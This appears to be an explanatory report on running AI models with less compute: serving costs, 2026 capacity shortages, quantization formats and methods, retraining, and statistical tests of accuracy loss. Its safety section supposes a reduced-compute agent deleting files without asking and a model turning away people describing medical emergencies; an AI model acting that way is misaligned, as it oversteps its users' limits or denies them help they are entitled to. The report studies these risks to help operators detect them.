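# Running AI models with less compute: throttling, reduced precision and what they do to quality and safety

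## Why deployed models are run with less compute, and what can be cut

A company trains an AI model once and then runs it for every request. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes compute (processor time, memory and electricity). To use less of it, operators round the model's numbers to fewer bits, shorten the reasoning it does before it answers, send some requests to a smaller model, or cap each customer's use. A large service may do several of these at once. Some of these methods have no measurable effect, while others make the answers worse. A few may change how a model responds to dangerous requests, which ordinary quality tests do not cover.

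### What happens when a model answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It computes each token using its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training. Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The memory that parameters take up depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each number or compute with it. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, the precision at which most models are released, and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

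A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. They store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (short for "keys and values") so that later tokens can use them without recomputing them. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The user's wait for the first output, called the time to first token, is the time the request spends in a queue plus the time prefill takes. After that, the speed of decode determines how quickly the rest of the answer appears.

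The two stages strain the hardware differently, and most of the economics of serving follows from this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by a research group of how many tokens the world's chips could produce, works through an example: Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out. The simplifying assumption is that each stage takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or moving the data:

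t = max(t_compute, t_memory)

Prefill needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Moving the weights from memory to the processors takes 0.9 milliseconds in total, however many users there are, so with more than a handful of users the arithmetic sets the pace. In decode the chips must read the weights again for every single token. At the rack's memory speed of 576 terabytes a second, 500 gigabytes takes 0.87 milliseconds, and a thousand tokens therefore take 868. Reading each user's KV cache adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer. For B users at once:

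t_decode ≈ 868 + 0.5B milliseconds

The arithmetic for those thousand tokens takes at most half a millisecond per user. With 100 users, the rack therefore spends 918 milliseconds moving data and at most 50 milliseconds calculating. Generation is slow because the processors are waiting for data from memory.

The same formula explains batching, which means serving many users in one pass. The hardware reads the weights once for the whole batch. Going from 100 users to 800 raises the decode time from 918 milliseconds to 1,268, so the system produces eight times the output in 38% more time. In this example the gain stops at around 870 users, where the arithmetic for both stages together takes as long as the memory traffic. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops at about 130 users. Real racks fall short of all these figures. When Epoch AI fitted the performance model to measured runs, the hardware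 reached about 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of its rated memory speed.

Long conversations are also expensive to serve because the chips must read the whole KV cache for each new token. The cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and roughly 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. At the longer length, the caches of some 110 conversations take up as much memory as the entire model.

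Batching and speculative decoding both leave the model itself unchanged. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples decode throughput at a given batch size, for an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times. Because the full model checks every token, in principle users lose no quality. A sensible operator uses up savings like these before making cuts that could reduce quality.

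### Scarcity and cost in 2026

One reason to run deployed models with less compute is to save money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving tokens to customers, 135% more than a year earlier, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, which could also use any chips that customers don't need. Subscriptions add to the pressure because a flat monthly fee can't cover heavy use for long. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and chips, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a heavy user of an office suite costs its provider little more than a light one, whereas someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve.

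The other motive is scarcity, since chips may be unavailable at any price a customer would pay. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that its cloud division AWS had sold out for 2026 and largely for 2027, along with "a good chunk" of 2028 (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*). AWS reserves some capacity for customers who rent by the hour. Even so, practitioners quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) had trouble getting ordinary servers on demand from AWS and other providers. A week later, Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as quickly (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

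Even large buyers cannot always get the computing capacity they want. Google told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for Gemini, Google's family of models, and the limit was still in force in late June. Nusca (2026), citing the Financial Times in the Fortune newsletter *Google*, reports that the limit delayed some of Meta's AI projects and led Meta to encourage its staff to use fewer tokens. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company was "compute-constrained in the near term". Google also restricted other clients, according to The Star's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports* (2026).

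Individual subscribers faced tighter limits in December. One user of Google AI Ultra, the company's top subscription, logged usage before and after the 1 December reset and found that the weekly allowance on the larger plan had dropped from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300, a cut of some 40%. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google also removed two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon, which left subscribers with others that use up the allowance faster. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported that some of those complaining had just left ChatGPT, where a policy change for GPT-6.2 meant that they would use up their allowance 40% faster. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than the AWS and Meta cases, because the figure for the Google cut comes from one subscriber's log and a company may shrink an allowance simply to earn more from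 each customer.

The world as a whole was probably not yet short of compute in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips alone could serve every token then processed worldwide with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, provided that prompts stayed short or moderate. But the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing about 3.4-fold. Prompts were also getting longer, because software agents include long histories in them. Even when there is enough compute worldwide, a company can run short if it has bought too little. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. Buying too much erodes their margins, and buying too little sends customers to a rival. Shortages therefore tend to affect one company, at certain hours, for certain kinds of request,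 so an operator needs something it can cut at short notice.

### Four kinds of cut

Quantization reduces memory traffic by replacing a model's numbers with lower-precision approximations that take fewer bits to store. It works on the KV cache as well as on the weights. For Kimi K2.6 on the rack above, reading the weights for a thousand tokens would take nearly 3.5 seconds at 16 bits, compared with 0.87 seconds at 4 bits. A quantized model also fits on fewer chips, or leaves room on the same chips for more users. The model keeps its name and, if anything, answers faster. Customers who notice the change will do so through the quality of the answers.

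Operators can save tokens by having a model reason less. Many current models write out a long chain of working before they reply, and the operator pays the same rate for the working as for the reply. If a model thinks for 10,000 tokens and answers in 500, generating the output costs about 21 times as much as generating the answer alone. Most providers offer a reasoning effort setting, and lowering it cuts both cost and waiting time. Users with easy questions may well prefer the result, but those with hard questions are the first to object. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how developers complained after Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort in March 2026.

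An operator can also avoid running the large model. A router is a component that decides which model handles each request. Heim's example is ChatGPT's Auto mode, which sends a question about the weather to a fast model and a difficult question to one that reasons for longer. A fallback model is a cheaper model used when the preferred one is unavailable or the user has reached a limit. By Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-5.4 mini cost roughly a seventh as much per output token as GPT-5.5, although price is only a loose guide to what a model costs to run. An operator can also run only part of a model, for instance by skipping some of its layers. Whether users notice any of this depends first on whether the screen shows which model replied.

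The last kind of cut leaves the model unchanged but gives users less of it, through rate limits, queues, slower output or a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). Shortening the context can save a lot of compute. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a fortyfold difference. People notice usage limits immediately. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude were posting screenshots of five-hour allowances that had lasted 20 minutes. They may not notice a shorter context, though. If the service drops the oldest part of a long conversation without notifying the user, the model may lose an early instruction, such as never to email a client without asking first.

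### What the user can see

The four kinds of cut differ most in how easily users can notice them. Users who get an error message or a place in a queue know they have no answer yet, and can wait, pay more or go elsewhere. A worse answer is harder to notice because it looks like any other answer. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a better reply one time and a worse one the next, and a single bad reply is not evidence of a change. The subscriber with the usage log needed a few days to measure Google's quota cut. Measuring a small fall in quality requires a fixed set of questions, many repetitions and a record of the model's earlier performance.

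Operators have an incentive to lower quality rather than limit use, because users complain about a rate limit within hours but may not complain about a slightly worse model for weeks. An unannounced downgrade is any reduction in service, deliberate or accidental, that the operator doesn't tell users about. Users can still notice one, as subscribers did when they found Google's new quota within days.

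A visible cut can still do harm, because the customer who sees it may not be the person who depends on the result. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had come to rely on Gemini to flag harmful posts and root out scams. Nobody has reported that Google's limit weakened that work. If it had, the people reading the scams would not have known about the rejected requests that Meta's engineers could see.

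### When a cut becomes a safety matter

A cut causes a safety-relevant failure when it changes a model's refusals, honesty, bias, tool use or timely action in a way that can cause harm. Loss of quality alone does not count. The comparison is always with the same model before the cut. For lower precision, that is the 16-bit baseline, meaning the model at the precision in which its developer released it, usually 16 bits per number. If the original model also explains how to make a nerve agent, the cut did not cause that failure.

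By this definition, it is a safety failure when an agent that used to ask before deleting files now deletes them without asking. It is also one when a model starts turning away people who describe a medical emergency, since a model can refuse too much as well as too little. Clumsier prose and a lower score on a mathematics exam are not safety failures. Some cases are harder to classify. A weakened model that gets a drug dose wrong has lost quality, though somebody may still be hurt. The error would become a safety failure if the model's conduct had also changed, for example if the original model warned the user to check with a pharmacist and the reduced-compute version gives the wrong dose without that warning.

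This report treats damage to quality and damage to safety separately because an average can hide the damage to safety almost completely. If one in a thousand requests to a service is harmful, and a cut in compute lowers the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) from 99% to 79%, harmful answers become 21 times as common. But the share of all requests that the model handles properly falls by only 0.02 percentage points, far less than the ordinary noise in a quality score.

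Safety checks also use compute. Google subscribers complained in December that background checks were using up part of their allowances, and an operator looking for savings might be tempted to reduce such checks before cutting anything customers would notice. But a smaller, faster model may be safer in a machine that has to act by a deadline. A car that must avoid a pedestrian, for example, needs to recognise the person in time, and even an accurate recognition fails if it comes too late.

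## Lowering precision: how it works and which method to choose

Quantizing a model, or part of one, means rounding each number to the nearest entry on a short list. A 4-bit list has at most 16 entries. Most current 4-bit schemes use a list called E2M1, in which one bit holds the sign, two hold the exponent and one holds the mantissa (the significant digits). It contains the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign.

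### Scale, round and rescale

Real weights are much smaller than most of the numbers on that list. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, found that the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, mostly lie between about 0.002 and 0.03 in size. Rounding them directly would turn nearly all of them into zero. The software therefore divides a group of weights by a shared number, the scale, before it rounds, and stores the scale next to the rounded values. When the chip needs a weight, it multiplies the stored value by the scale. For a weight x, a scale s and a stored value q:

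q = round(x / s)

restored weight = s × q

The simplest way to set the scale is to divide the largest weight in the group by 6, which maps that weight to the top entry of the list. For the weights 0.12, −0.03, 0.30 and 0.05, the scale is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05.

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Divided by 0.05 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 6 | 1 |
| Rounded to the list | 2 | −0.5 | 6 | 1 |
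| Multiplied by 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Two weights come back exactly and the other two are off by a sixth. Now suppose the third weight is 3.0 instead of 0.30. The scale rises to 0.5, and after division the other three are 0.24, −0.06 and 0.10. All three round to zero because of one unusually large weight, called an outlier.

Smaller groups limit this damage because an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), by researchers at Meta, reports that 20% of activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text) became zero with one scale for every 32 numbers, and 13% with one for every 16.

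The gaps between the values E2M1 can represent cause another kind of error. It has no value between 4 and 6, so a number that scales to 5 is off by a fifth after rounding. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. With a scale of 6.5, the 30 becomes 4.62, rounds to 4 and comes back as 26. If the largest number is scaled to 4 instead of 6, the scale is 10 and all four numbers come back exactly. The paper's method tries both scales on each block and keeps the better one. Keeping only the scales of Llama-3.1-8B at high precision barely improved the model. Nearly all the damage came from rounding the values themselves, especially those near 5.

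### The main number formats

INT8 represents values with 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, and INT4 with 16. FP8 is a floating-point format whose values are dense near zero and sparser further out. Its usual version, E4M3, reaches 448. INT8 can place all 256 of its levels between −1 and 1, where E4M3 has only 113. Weights fall in a narrow range, and INT8 reproduced them more faithfully than FP8 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. E4M3 did better on activations, which have outliers.

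At 4 bits the differences are much larger. When Zhao and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen3-8B to INT4, its score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from 73% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. With NVFP4 it fell only to 71%. However, the INT4 version used one scale for a whole row of numbers and the NVFP4 version used one for every 16, so the two differed in group size as well as in the list of values each format can represent. INT4 is much safer when an operator applies it only to the weights, in small groups. The ready-made INT4 models compared in *QUASAR* (2026) have one scale for every 32 or 128 weights.

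MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use the E2M1 list but differ in their scales. MXFP4, a standard from an industry group, the Open Compute Project, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, which must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, has one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which can fall between powers of two, and one further scale for the whole array. For the four weights above, the standard MXFP4 rule gives a scale of 0.0625, and the weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25. Leaving aside the array-wide scale, the nearest NVFP4 scale is about 0.0508, and the same weight becomes 0.305. The Meta researchers estimated that allowing scales between powers of two enlarges a chip's matrix-multiplication units by 12.6%, while going from blocks of 32 to blocks of 16 adds only 2%.

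The scales also take up memory. A block of 16 numbers in NVFP4 needs 16 × 4 bits for the numbers and 8 bits for their scale, which is 72 bits in total, or 4.5 bits per number. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 70 × 4.5 / 8 = 39.4 gigabytes in NVFP4. The figures for INT4 below assume a 16-bit scale for each group.

| Format | Entries on the list | Numbers per scale | Bits per number | 70 billion parameters |
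|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | floating-point | no scale | 16 | 140 GB |
| INT8 | 256, evenly spaced | a whole row | about 8 | 70 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3) | floating-point, up to 448 | a row or a large block | about 8 | 70 GB |
| INT4 | 16, evenly spaced | 32 to 128 | 4.1 to 4.5 | 36 to 39 GB |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | 4.25 | 37 GB |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | 4.5 | 39 GB |

Some integer formats also store an offset, so the list of values doesn't have to be centred on zero. *QATFactory* (2026) covers one of these, Q4_K, which groups 256 weights into eight sub-blocks of 32. The format also quantizes each sub-block's scale and offset to 6 bits each. The total again comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

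Real models are slightly larger than the table suggests, because some layers usually stay at higher precision. Nvidia (2026) offers an NVFP4 version of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is about 1.6 terabytes, or 4.6 bits per parameter.

### How much faster a smaller model can run

Because the chip rereads the weights for every token, its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read) sets a ceiling on speed for a single user:

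tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

Each chip in the rack from Epoch AI's example reads 8 terabytes a second. At 16 bits, one chip needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. In NVFP4, the read takes 4.9 milliseconds and the limit rises to 203 tokens a second. If the chip reaches only 30% of its rated memory speed, as Epoch AI's fit suggested, the limits fall to 17 and 61. In both cases, the NVFP4 limit is about 3.6 times higher because the format uses an average of 4.5 bits per weight instead of 16.

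An operator rarely gets the full 3.6-fold speedup, because rounding the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache or speed up the arithmetic that limits large batches. With a single user, other delays can take up most of the time. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports 199 tokens a second for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, mostly at 4 or 8 bits, so by the formula eight chips with that bandwidth could generate well over a thousand tokens a second. The LMSYS engineers found that, for small batches, starting many small operations one after another could take longer than running them. In that case, reducing the precision of the weights further would add little speed.

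### Weights, activations and the KV cache

Engineers label a quantized model by the number of bits in its weights and activations, so W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. A chip running a W4A16 model reads the 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits and then multiplies. *Kimi K3 NVFP4*, a W4A16 version of Kimi K3, keeps the savings in memory and bandwidth but does its arithmetic at 16-bit speed, according to its developer. Weight-only quantization therefore helps decode, which is limited by memory traffic, much more than prefill.

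Speeding up the arithmetic requires low-precision activations as well as weights, and a chip with circuits for them. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, an Nvidia report by Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), says NVFP4 arithmetic runs at two to three times the speed of FP8. Mixing formats can lose this gain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations currently has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. On chips without 4-bit arithmetic, storing activations in 4 bits can still save memory and traffic between chips. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) achieved both savings in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, training models on Nvidia's older Hopper chips with the main calculations left in FP8.

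Activations are harder to round than weights because they contain outliers and change with every request. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on six small models, raising activations from 4 to 6 bits while leaving weights at 4 increased average accuracy by 1.74 percentage points.

Quantizing the KV cache saves memory in each conversation and time whenever the chip reads the cache. In a 128,000-token conversation with Kimi K2.6, halving the bits per value would free more than 2 gigabytes per user. Services that run agents with long histories may gain more from this than from quantizing the weights, but services with short conversations gain little. The cache has fewer outliers than other activations, and Zhao and colleagues found that INT8 reproduced it better than FP8. Many operators still use FP8, and Nvidia's instructions for running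 Kimi K3 include setting the cache to FP8.

### Choosing how to round

It makes sense to start with the method that takes the least compute and stop at the first one whose result passes the operator's tests. Rounding to nearest takes the least. As in the worked example, it moves each number to the closest entry without considering the other numbers. This is usually enough for FP8, and according to Xin and colleagues it often works in NVFP4 too for very large models. Small models at 4 bits tend to need a method that takes more compute.

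GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by the weights 0.12 and 0.06 and adds the results. If the two inputs are usually about equal, the output depends mainly on the sum of the weights, 0.18. With a scale of 0.05, rounding each weight to the nearest multiple gives 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to 0.15. GPTQ also rounds 0.12 to 0.10, but it adds the missing 0.02 to the second weight and rounds the resulting 0.08 to 0.10. The weights now sum to 0.20, so the layer's output is closer to the original, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with simple rounding.

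AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights that usually multiply large inputs, because errors in those weights do more harm. It multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged. On an evenly spaced list this reduces the relative error, since the weight grows while the steps stay the same size. It can also help with the E2M1 list. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10, but multiplying it by 1.25 first gives 0.15, which the list can represent exactly.

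Both methods need calibration data, a sample of text that the operator runs through the model to see which inputs are large and which are correlated. Operators also use this data to set the scales for activations in advance. The sample can be small. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a model with 75 billion parameters that Nvidia calibrated on 256 examples from the model's fine-tuning data, each up to about 4,000 tokens for the FP8 version and 65,000 for NVFP4. If the sample contains no harmful requests, GPTQ and AWQ don't measure which weights matter for refusing them.

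The gains from better rounding are modest and depend on the format. Frumkin and colleagues found that GPTQ beat rounding to nearest by an average of 1.32 points in MXFP4 and 0.78 in NVFP4 across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried rotation, which mixes the numbers in a block so that an outlier spreads over many of them and the block's maximum falls. Rotating blocks of 32 raised scores by 1.17 points in MXFP4 but lowered them by 0.45 in NVFP4, perhaps because NVFP4's finer scales already handled most outliers. The spread between recipes within one format was as large as the gap between the formats. A bad result with one recipe is therefore weak evidence against the format, and a recipe that worked for MXFP4 should be tested again before it is used for NVFP4. The gains from GPTQ shrank as the models grew, so operators of models a hundred times larger should expect less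 from it.

If the result is still too poor, the next step is to leave sensitive layers at higher precision. This often adds little to the model's size, because the sensitive layers tend to be small. Most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters are in many separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. In the FP8 version of its 75-billion-parameter model, Nvidia rounded the experts and some other large layers. It kept the attention projections (which help to combine information from different tokens) and the input and output layers at 16 bits, and the small layer that routes tokens to experts at 32. Software can also set the precision of each layer. The AutoQuantize setting tested in *QUASAR* assigns each layer NVFP4, FP8 or BF16 while keeping the average within 5.5 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters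 then takes up 48 gigabytes, 9 more than with plain NVFP4.

### Retraining the model to tolerate rounding

The methods above are all forms of post-training quantization, which is applied to a finished model. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. The training software keeps a precise master copy of every weight. At each step it runs the model with rounded versions of these weights, measures the error and works out how to change each weight. A small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated slope is zero. To get around this, the software usually uses the straight-through estimator: it calculates the slope as if no rounding had taken place and applies the change to the master copy. For example, with a scale of 0.05, a master weight of 0.12 is rounded to a working weight of 0.10. Small increases accumulate in the master weight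 until it passes 0.125, when the working weight jumps to 0.15.

Training a quantized model is difficult because an operator who downloads a model seldom has the data or software to repeat the several stages of training that followed its initial training. These stages include fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the operator trains on whatever data is available, the quantized model learns to imitate that data and can lose what it learned in the later stages.

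Distillation avoids this by using the 16-bit model as a teacher. The quantized student reads the same text as the teacher, and training pushes its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every token y in the vocabulary:

D = Σ p_teacher(y) × log( p_teacher(y) / p_student(y) )

It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Xin and colleagues compared the methods on several Nvidia models in NVFP4. These are the scores, in percent, on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students:

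| Model | 16-bit baseline | Post-training quantization | Quantization-aware training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49 billion parameters) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7 billion) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

For the largest of the three models, distillation recovered 13.3 of the 13.7 points lost. It recovered a smaller share of the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the same model scored 66.5 before quantization, 62.1 after it and 64.5 after distillation. For AceReason, a model that got much of its skill from reinforcement learning, quantization-aware training did far more damage than the rounding it was meant to repair. The scores for the retrained models are somewhat inflated, because the team tested ten saved versions of each and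 reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. This may be why one distilled model appears to outperform its teacher.

Distillation takes little compute compared with the original training. The 49-billion-parameter model needed about 0.3 billion tokens, and the others needed between 0.8 and 6 billion. The choice of text matters little. AceReason recovered its mathematics score after distillation on programming text alone, and even after distillation on random tokens it performed about as well as it had after post-training quantization.

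In the same work, the largest model had an average prediction error of 0.408 on held-out text, both at 16 bits and after quantization-aware training. But its divergence from the 16-bit model was 0.311 after that training, compared with 0.004 after distillation. The comparison favours distillation, which trains directly for low divergence, but the 0.311 still shows that the retrained model gave noticeably different probabilities while predicting text as well as before. This bears on safety because refusals also come from the later stages of training. An operator who retrains a quantized model on general data has changed more than its precision and should test its refusals again.

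### Models whose official version is low-precision

Several leading open models no longer have a 16-bit release to compare with. During post-training, DeepSeek rounded the experts of DeepSeek-V4 to MXFP4 and trained the model to tolerate the rounding. The model card lists the finished models as 4-bit for the experts and 8-bit for most other parameters. Even the base models, which predate post-training, are mostly 8-bit.

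The training followed the procedure above, except that the software rounded the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits and then expanded them to FP8 for the calculation. FP8 has two more exponent bits than E2M1, enough to absorb the differences between neighbouring scales if those differences are not too large. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition, so the expansion lost no information and the existing FP8 training software could run unchanged. When the model generated text during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the real 4-bit weights instead of simulated ones, so the answers that training rewarded came from the same weights that users would later get.

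Moonshot AI took this route earlier with Kimi K2 Thinking, released in 2025, training its experts to run as INT4 weights. It did so because it had found that ordinary quantization often badly hurt reasoning models, which write very long outputs. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports roughly doubled generation speed and gives every benchmark result at INT4. For Kimi K3, the company trained with MXFP4 experts and 8-bit activations from the first round of fine-tuning onward, leaving the attention layers at higher precision. Soon after the release, a user on the model's download page asked when a BF16 version would come, and another replied that there wasn't one. K3 still scored close to leading Western models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

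For such models, the baseline is the official low-bit release. Converting the weights to 16 bits only stores the same few values in more bits. A host can, however, exceed the official precision by using higher-precision activations. For example, the W4A16 version of Kimi K3 has the same expert weights as Moonshot's release but uses 16-bit activations, whereas Moonshot trained with 8-bit ones.

"Reduced precision" therefore means little unless the operator names both the starting point and the parts that changed. When Nvidia compared its NVFP4 version of Kimi K3 with "the original", the original already had 4-bit experts. Converting those experts to NVFP4 could have left their values unchanged, because both formats use the same E2M1 values and NVFP4's scales include powers of two. The clearest reduction was in the attention layers, which Nvidia took from 16 bits to 8. The two versions scored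 within a percentage point of each other on all six benchmarks. This result is evidence about 8-bit attention, but it doesn't measure how much a model loses when someone rounds its experts from 16 bits to 4.

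## Measuring what lower precision costs in accuracy

The usual way to find out what rounding has cost is to run both versions of a model on the same benchmark and divide one score by the other. If the 16-bit baseline gets 80% and the 4-bit version 78%, the retained score, which vendors often call recovery, is 97.5%. On multiple-choice tests this ratio flatters a damaged model, because guessing earns points. The INT4 version of Qwen3-8B that fell from 73% to 25% on MMLU kept 34% of its score by plain division, though it did no better than chance. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, subtract the guessing score first:

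retention = (quantized score − guessing score) / (baseline score − guessing score)

By this measure the INT4 version kept nothing, and the NVFP4 version, which scored 71%, kept 46/48, or 96%.

### Comparing two versions token by token

A benchmark score reflects only whether the final answers were right. An operator can detect smaller changes by giving the full-precision and lower-precision versions the same existing text and recording the probabilities each assigns to the next token at each position. Because the text is fixed, an early disagreement between the versions doesn't change the input for later predictions.

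KL divergence, the quantity that distillation minimises, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the baseline gives one token 90% and another 10%, while the quantized version gives them 80% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the divergence at that position is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) ≈ 0.037

A simpler measure is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both versions rank the same token first. In this example they agree, so the measure shows no change. But if the service samples tokens from these probabilities, it will now pick the second token twice as often.

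### When the score stays level and the answers change

Another measure is the number of benchmark questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found many flips in compressed models whose accuracy had hardly changed, and the same models did significantly worse in open-ended conversation.

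Flips are very common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each of one compressed model on one task. The median change in score was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of changed results was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme of these, a GPTQ version of a 7-billion-parameter model got 34 questions wrong on a 198-question test that the original had got right, and got 34 others right that the original had got wrong.

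A paired test makes use of these changes. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Quantized version right | Quantized version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 750 | 50 |
| Baseline wrong | 50 | 150 |

If a model and its quantized version each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, accuracy stays at 80% even if 100 results change, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a form of McNemar's 1947 test for comparing the versions. The test ignores the 900 questions whose results stayed the same and treats the other 100 as coin tosses. If quantization did no overall harm, each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A fair coin would give at least 50 losses in 100 tosses 54% of the time, so the test shows no sign of overall harm.

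Now suppose that the 100 changes are 65 losses and 35 gains. The quantized version scores 77%, and fair coins would produce a result that lopsided only about 0.2% of the time. Someone who compared 80% with 77% as if they came from two separate exams would get a probability of about 5% and might put the drop down to chance. The paired test is sharper because its margin of error depends only on the answers that changed:

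standard error = √(share of changed answers / number of questions) = √(0.10 / 1,000) = 1 percentage point

With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of 0.3 points in a model with 70 billion parameters.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent, because a small test can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, Singh proposes setting a margin, the largest tolerable difference, in advance and then checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. In the 50–50 example, the interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, which supports a claim of equivalence within 2 points but not within 1. If 12% of answers change, Singh calculates that an operator should plan on at least 1,855 questions for a 2-point margin and four times as many for a 1-point margin. GPQA Diamond, a test popular with model vendors, has 198. Singh also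 audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None used a margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim.

Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Kübler and colleagues point out that many flips have nothing to do with quantization. Running Llama-3.1-8B a second time flipped 1.3% of its results, and changing the software or the chips flipped up to 2.8%, because small rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic depend on the order of the additions. An FP8 version of the model flipped 8.7% of results without losing any measurable accuracy, while a version with an FP8 KV cache flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to whether a model got worse, but it does show how much of the old testing still applies. At a 9% flip rate, a company that has checked the baseline on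 500 of its own cases should expect about 45 results to change, even if its overall score does not.

### The case that 8 and 4 bits cost almost nothing

There is strong evidence that FP8 costs little accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested FP8 versions of three models, with 8, 24 and 70 billion parameters, on 20,000 to 25,000 questions each. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant in paired tests. The 4-bit weight-only versions of the two smaller models had real losses, of 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for the 24-billion-parameter model.

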